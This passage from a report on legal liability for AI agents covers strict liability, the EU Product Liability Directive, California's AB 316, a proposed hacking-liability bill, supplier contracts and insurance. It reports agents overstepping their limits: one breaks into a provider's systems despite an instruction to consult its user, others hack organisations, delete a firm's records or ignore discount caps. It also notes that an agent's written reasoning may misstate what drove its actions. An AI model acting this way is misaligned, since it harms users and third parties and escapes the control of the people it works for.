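Some members of the group also applied the earlier argument to the law, saying that people who know agents are unpredictable can't use surprise as an excuse. This is too broad as a legal test because it would make every loss foreseeable. The group thought foreseeability would remain a problem unless somebody defined the type of harm.

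### What the agent's written reasoning proves

Before the break-in, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it would normally consult Alice. Her lawyer would certainly want to use this, because it suggests that the agent had received her instruction and disregarded it, so a better-worded instruction might have made no difference.

However, like any explanation a model writes, this text may misstate what determined the action. It is probably better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, like the one Crane got from his coding agent, because the agent wrote it before acting and before anyone asked it to explain itself. It still needs support from other evidence, such as repeated runs with the same instruction.

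The reasoning also doesn't prove that any person intended the break-in. A court can often treat an agent's action as intended by whoever gave the instructions it followed, but if the agent departed from its instructions, there may be no human intention behind the action. This can defeat a claim that requires intent or knowledge, but negligence requires neither.

### Strict liability and its alternatives

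Under strict liability, a claimant would need to show that the agent, or a defect in it, caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Z would not have to find out whether the fault was in the model, Y's instructions or the browser tool. IMDA's group considered making several parties, such as the model developer, the agent provider and the deployer, liable together. Z could then claim from any of them, and they would split the compensation according to how much control each had. Alternatively, the law could name one party to pay first and recover money from the others.

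The argument for this is partly about fairness to victims, who didn't choose the agent and can't inspect it. Suppliers would also have a stronger reason to limit what their agents can do. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an old precedent, water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner was liable without proof of carelessness because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. Some members of the group found the comparison with an out-of-control agent useful, while others doubted that agents should count as dangerous things.

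The main objection is that harm from an agent can spread much further than the flood from a burst reservoir. An agent can send a false message to millions of people or disrupt a service that thousands of firms use. Small suppliers could face claims far larger than their revenue, and some would leave the market. Insurers might also find such claims difficult to price.

Strict liability can give suppliers a financial reason to invest in safety, which weakens critics' further objection that nobody has such a reason when careful and careless suppliers are treated alike. Suppose a supplier's agents cause ten accidents a year, costing $200,000 each, and $1 million of testing would reduce these to two. If the supplier has to pay for every accident, testing would save it $1.6 million in accident costs, more than the testing costs. The objection does apply when precautions don't reduce accidents much,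 or when the supplier is too poor to pay claims and has little to lose. It also applies to users, who may become careless if the supplier always pays.

As a compromise, a law could restrict strict liability to high-risk uses or to agents sold to consumers, cap the amount, or cover only parties within a certain number of steps from the agent. In the PocketOS case, a one-step limit might cover PocketOS but not the rental firms, and a two-step limit would add those firms but not their customers. Such limits make liability easier to insure, though they can look arbitrary to those just outside them.

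Another option is to still require fault or a defect but make either easier to prove. A court could presume that a supplier was at fault if it failed to keep proper logs, unless the supplier showed otherwise. This addresses the claimant's main difficulty without making suppliers pay for every accident. It is probably the best place to start for strangers like Z.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

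The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive combines strict liability with rules that help claimants prove their case. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Under the new directive, software, including AI systems, counts as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

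A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it took care. A product is defective when it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The provider that builds an agent would normally be the manufacturer, and a company that develops an agent for its own use also counts as one. A retailer that only uses an agent supplied by another company generally doesn't, unless it substantially modifies the agent. A model developer can also be liable if its model is a defective component of the agent.

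Only natural persons can claim in their own right, so a company can't, although an insurer that has paid a person's claim can take it over. The directive covers these kinds of loss:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes

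According to its recitals, purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination doesn't trigger liability on its own, and a person who can recover deleted data at no cost may have suffered no material loss.

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

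A further presumption applies to complex products. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure of evidence, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In most cases it can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

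These rules would help someone injured by an AI system, but they don't reach most of the product decisions discussed so far.

| What the agent does | Who suffers | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts an 85% discount | The seller | No, because the seller is a company and its loss is purely financial |
| Offers a price that the shop then cancels | The customer | No, because losing a bargain is purely financial |
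| Deletes a rental firm's bookings | The firm and its customers | No, because the data is professional and the customers lose only time or money |
| Exposes strangers' documents, as Alice's agent did | Cloud provider and the strangers | Probably not, because Z is a company and the agent leaked the strangers' data without destroying it |
| Erases a family's only copies of its photos | The family | Yes, if a defect caused it and the loss has a monetary value |
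| Releases a faulty update that makes a home heater catch fire | The householder | Yes, for injury and damage to the home |

The heater case matters most to product teams because an agent's release of code is a product decision. The heater's manufacturer is liable for a defective update under its control, whether an engineer or an agent released it. A company that lets agents update physical products therefore faces a greater risk of liability under the directive than one that lets them set prices.

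### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and it applies to deployers as well as model developers.

The claimant must still prove negligence or another legal wrong, and the defendant can dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. If Alice's agent had hacked a Californian company, Y could not have denied responsibility on the ground that the agent did it, but it could still have argued that it had tested the agent thoroughly and that nobody could have foreseen the break-in.

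These two arguments can sound similar, and courts may have trouble separating them. A reasonable distinction is that evidence about what the defendant knew, tested and controlled is still relevant, but the fact that no person chose the action is not. On this reading, AB 316 changes little for a company like Air Canada, which would have lost anyway. It may mainly stop defendants from using the agent's autonomy to avoid questions about their own conduct.

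### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The bill that Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October 2026 deals only with hacking. They proposed it after AI agents broke into several organisations' systems that year. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional conduct, and Dickinson Wright points out that intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

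Under the bill described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them.

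It is unclear how an agent can be reckless, since recklessness normally means that a person knew of a risk and took it anyway. Hawley describes the rule more clearly in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, as one for users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". Alice would probably not be liable under that version, because she had told her agent to ask first. Whether Y would be liable would depend on what it knew about the agent's ability to hack and what it had done to prevent hacking.

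Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes Senator Josh Hawley as seeking strict liability for developers. The bill as MeriTalk reports it is milder than that, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defence. Hawley's earlier proposal, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would classify AI systems as products so that consumers could sue, according to his office's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI* (2025). But that bill also refers to a developer's failure to exercise reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025), and classifying software as a product doesn't by itself make its maker liable regardless of fault.

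Hawley argues for liability on the grounds that developers will take more care over safety if they have to pay for the damage. Reason argues that his bills would set back American AI and the economy. The White House has favoured voluntary commitments, which Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed at a hearing on 30 September because companies could stop following them. Krishnan reports that the hearing ended without agreement. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a week later a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers.

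The AI Agent Accountability Act was still a proposal when the law firm Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. In the meantime, claimants are relying on existing law. The firm notes that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed, without deciding whether the company was liable. Even if Congress passes the Hawley-Murphy bill, it will not cover a company whose agent posts the wrong price or refuses a valid refund, because neither mistake involves hacking.

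## Contracts and insurance between companies and developers

A deployer that has compensated customers, or sold goods at the wrong price, may want the developers to cover some of the loss. A contract the deployer accepted before the incident, often by clicking a button, usually determines whether they have to. That contract is normally with the agent provider, which has its own contract with the model developer. A deployer that loses money through a fault in the model may therefore have no contract with the company that trained it.

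### The "solely responsible" clause

On 9 November 2026 Dickinson Wright reported that a major provider's updated Commercial Terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The provider is almost certainly Meta. Meta's proposed Commercial Terms used those words and added that customers "assume any and all risks" of the AI features and their output, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*.

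The terms cover any business use of Meta's products, including advertisements, business pages, product catalogues and WhatsApp Business accounts. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, citing Adweek, says the clause also covered changes made by the AI features, even when Meta had switched a feature on automatically. If such a feature rewrote a shop's advertisement to promise refunds the shop doesn't offer, the shop would be responsible, even though no employee had chosen to use the feature. Meta told Adweek that advertisers can opt out of individual features at any time.

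The clause is not in force. Meta planned to introduce it on 30 October and then on 20 November, but paused the new terms a few days before the law firm's article appeared. TradingPedia's *Meta Delays Rollout of Planned Commercial Terms Revision* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes Meta as wanting to "take our time to get this right". The Commercial Terms of March 2024 still apply, as does a narrower clause in Meta's terms for AI-generated advertisements. Under that clause, advertisers who choose to use or post AI-generated content are solely responsible for deciding whether it is correct and fit to publish, so their responsibility at least follows from their own choice.

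The pause may not help a company whose customers talk to one of Meta's Business Agents, because those agents have separate Business AI Terms, which are not among the four documents Meta listed in its notice. According to National Law Review, the terms exclude Meta's liability for lost profits and revenue as far as the law permits. They also require the company to cover Meta's losses and legal fees if somebody makes a claim over the company's use of the agent.

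### What each side promises

To recover a loss for breach of contract, the deployer has to show that the supplier broke a promise, and the supplier will look for breaches by the deployer.

Some contract terms concern permitted use. Anthropic's Acceptable Use Policy, updated with effect from 12 November 2026, also applies to companies that get its Claude models through a cloud provider or reseller, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). A company with a public chatbot could breach the policy because of what its users do. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that the policy also requires a person to have the authority to review and change the model's recommendations in high-risk uses in health, law and finance. A lender that lets an agent refuse loans by itself might break this rule, though a shop that uses one to sell headphones probably wouldn't.

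A deployer that breaches its contract can lose the service. Anthropic may suspend access without liability if it finds a security or compliance problem, according to ConductAtlas' *anthropic commercial terms*, an automated summary that nobody at the tracking service has checked. A retailer could lose its pricing agent in the busiest week of the year and have no claim for the lost sales, so it should try to negotiate a notice period.

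Suppliers promise much less about results. UK law implies a promise to provide a service with reasonable care and skill, though suppliers often replace it with a promise to follow good industry practice. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that both promises concern how the supplier develops the agent and neither guarantees accurate output. Good practice might include testing for invented facts, starting with tightly restricted agents and documenting known limitations. A supplier that did all this could have kept its promise even if its model then posted an 85% discount.

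Disclaimers shift more of the risk to the customer. The coding-agent provider Replit makes customers solely responsible for evaluating AI output before they use it, according to an extract published by ConductAtlas. This makes sense when a programmer reads a draft first, but much less sense when an agent acts on its own output. In the case Huang retold, Replit's agent deleted the executives' records before the entrepreneur could evaluate anything.

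Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) advises suppliers to attach a schedule listing what the agent may do, which systems it may reach and when a person must approve an action. Customers should want one too, but the contract should specify which party must enforce each limit. Otherwise, "The agent may not offer discounts above 30%" could mean that the supplier promises to prevent them, or that the customer must.

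The deployer also needs access to evidence. It may know that the model ignored a 30% limit, but not whether the supplier's tests had already revealed the problem. Mondaq's *Contracting For Agentic AI Solutions* recommends including audit rights like those in outsourcing contracts, in which one company hires another to run part of its business. Without such rights or the supplier's logs, the deployer might have to sue to find out whether it has a good claim.

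### Caps, excluded losses and indemnities

A liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, cap both parties' liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. Because the cap counts only fees already paid, new customers can recover less. A company that pays $5,000 a month and suffers a loss after two months has a cap of $10,000.

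The same clause excludes indirect and consequential losses, such as lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. For many deployers this exclusion is worse than the cap, because lost revenue and lost data are the main losses a company would want to claim when an agent sets a wrong price or deletes a database.

OpenAI revised the terms for its new ChatGPT Business Hub on 18 November 2026, after lawyers criticised the original version. The terms now contain a release, in which the business gives up certain claims tied to its Business Agent and the use of customer data with that agent, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. One lawyer told Digiday that a customer could still sue for money but would give up the right to seek certain court orders. Another described the release more broadly, as a waiver of certain claims about using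 the Hub and its agents. The terms for companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's models may differ.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses, usually those from claims by outsiders. In 2024, Anthropic added one for business customers that covered claims that paid, authorised use of its services infringed patents, copyright or similar rights. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists several exclusions, including customers' changes to the output and combinations with other companies' technology. An indemnity like this wouldn't help a retailer whose agent gave customers the wrong price. It would also be hard to use for an agent that a provider had built by connecting the model to many other tools.

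### A $350,000 loss under a $60,000 cap

Suppose a fault in the model causes the $350,000 loss assumed earlier for the 85% discount. The deployer bought the agent directly from its developer and paid $60,000 over the past 12 months. Their contract caps liability at that amount. The table excludes the deployer's own legal costs.

| What the contract and the facts show | Developer pays | Deployer bears |
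|---|---|---|
| The developer broke no promise | $0 | $350,000 |
| The developer broke a promise, and the cap applies | $60,000 | $290,000 |
| The developer broke a promise, but the whole loss is excluded | $0 | $350,000 |
| An uncapped indemnity covers $200,000 of customers' claims, and the cap applies to the other $150,000 | $260,000 | $90,000 |
| The developer broke no promise, and the deployer must cover the $50,000 it spent defending a customer's claim | $0 | $400,000 |

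Even when the deployer proves a breach, it still bears 83% of the loss because of the cap. The indemnity in the fourth row leaves it much better off, but only because the parties negotiated one that covers pricing errors and is exempt from the cap.

The parties would probably argue hardest over whether the contract excludes the loss. Suppose $200 of the $500 lost on each order is profit the company would normally have made, and $300 is cost that the low price didn't cover. If the contract excludes only lost profit, $210,000 remains, so the deployer still recovers the full $60,000. But if it also excludes lost revenue, as Anthropic's does, the developer could argue that the entire $500 is revenue the shop failed to collect. The deployer would reply that the clause lists lost revenue as an example of indirect loss, and that money lost on the sale itself is direct.

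An agent provider can also have to cover losses caused by a faulty model. If it owes its customer $60,000 for such a loss, it may try to recover the money from the model developer, but its separate contract with the developer has its own liability cap and exclusions.

### Who should bear the risk of a faulty model

Suppliers argue that they can't see or control each use of a model, so they can't tell which customers rely on it to set prices. A supplier that receives $60,000 a year from such a customer would take on a risk many times that amount.

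A supplier could build some of that risk into its fees. If each customer had a 1% chance of a $350,000 loss each year, the expected loss would be $3,500 per customer, or about 6% of the fee. But if one bad model update harmed 200 customers on the same day, their losses would total $70 million, compared with $12 million in combined annual fees. This is the best argument for some kind of cap, because a supplier that goes bankrupt can't compensate anyone in full.

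Customers reply that they can't inspect or repair the model. National Law Review points out that Meta's proposed clause puts the risk on the party least able to see how the model behaves. The customers' argument is stronger for a ready-made agent than for a general toolkit, because buyers of ready-made agents have little or no ability to change how the agents work, according to Mondaq's article on agentic contracts.

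Both arguments are sound, and a contract can reflect both by keeping the ordinary cap for most losses and setting a higher one, such as three years' fees, for failures like a faulty technical control or an unannounced model update. In the example, the supplier would then pay up to $180,000 for such failures. A column in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, suggests a similar compromise: vendors would answer for known and foreseeable failures they chose not to address, but wouldn't have to make a perfect product.

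Few small customers can negotiate terms like these. National Law Review reports that Meta told businesses to stop using its products commercially if they disagreed with its new terms. IMDA's working group expected parties with little bargaining power to accept most of the risk. It suggested studying legal presumptions in their favour and simpler ways to resolve disputes.

### When a court can override a disclaimer

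Courts don't always enforce these clauses as written. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many exclusions and caps in a business's standard terms to be reasonable. A court can consider the parties' bargaining strength, whether the customer knew about the term, and, for a cap, whether the supplier could have insured against the loss. A $60,000 cap on a $60,000 contract might well pass this test. A clause disclaiming all responsibility for a safety feature the supplier advertised would be harder to defend. The Act may not protect a UK company if its contract is governed by another country's law, which can happen when it accepts a US supplier's standard terms.

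Australian law lets courts strike out unfair terms in standard contracts with small businesses. Meta's terms for managing virtual-reality headsets, which aren't an AI contract, add separate provisions for small Australian customers protected by that country's consumer law. A supplier can use separate provisions like these to comply without improving its terms for other customers.

Competition authorities and courts can also intervene. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority is investigating Meta's current and proposed business terms, and expects the first phase of fact-gathering to last until January 2027. Courts in Oslo and São Paulo temporarily blocked at least part of the new terms for the press organisations that sued, according to The Rio Times' *What Meta's New Terms Actually Say*. Those cases concern Meta's plan to collect content from businesses' websites, so they provide little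 evidence of whether the AI clause is fair.

A customer may try to get past a liability cap by proving gross negligence, which means carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should buy 10 chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, spending $100,000 instead of $1,000. The size of the error doesn't prove gross negligence by itself, but the customer would have a much better case if the supplier had seen the same loop in tests and released the agent anyway.

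### Why the contract doesn't bind outsiders

A contract generally binds only the companies that agreed to it. If a Meta agent's advice injured somebody who had never accepted Meta's terms, Meta couldn't defeat that person's claim by citing a shop's promise to take sole responsibility. The person would still need a legal ground for suing Meta, such as negligence. If the claim succeeded, Meta could ask the shop to reimburse it under an indemnity, but the injured person wouldn't have to wait for the two companies to settle that.

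The same rule prevents outsiders from using protections in the contract. A customer who loses money can't normally enforce the agent provider's indemnity to the shop, so it may be of little use to the customer if the shop goes bankrupt. Contracts can still affect outsiders indirectly. According to IMDA's paper, Singapore courts may consider the network of contracts around the parties when deciding whether one owed another a duty of care.

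### What insurance covers

Insurance might cover losses the deployer can't recover from its supplier, but several common policies would not cover the 85% discount. General liability insurance mainly covers injury to other people and damage to their property, whereas the electronics company lost its own money. Professional liability insurance covers certain claims by clients over faulty services, so it might cover wrong advice from an agent. Cyber insurance covers attacks and sometimes failures without an attacker, so it could help after a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Coverage in each case depends on the policy's exact wording.

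In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities connected with AI, including AI agents. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Because the exclusions are optional, two companies with the same type of policy may have different cover, and each needs to check its own policy at renewal.

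Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers legal claims against a company when its AI tool performs worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy might not cover a chatbot that had always been wrong 5% of the time, even if one of its errors was very expensive.

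If the electronics company had a policy that covered pricing errors with a $25,000 deductible, the company would pay the first $25,000 of the loss and the insurer would pay the remaining $325,000. The insurer could then usually pursue the developer in the company's place, but the same $60,000 cap would apply. If it recovered the full $60,000 and kept it, the insurer would bear $265,000, the developer $60,000 and the company $25,000. If the company had already released the developer from such claims, the insurer would bear the full $325,000 and might charge more for the policy or refuse to renew it.

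Insurers could also require safer agents. The SC Media column notes that cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication common by requiring it for coverage, and suggests they do the same for narrow permissions, human approval of high-impact actions, and monitoring. Narrow permissions are probably the easiest of these to check. An insurer can test whether a shop's system rejects an 85% discount, but would find it much harder to tell whether the person approving prices reads them.
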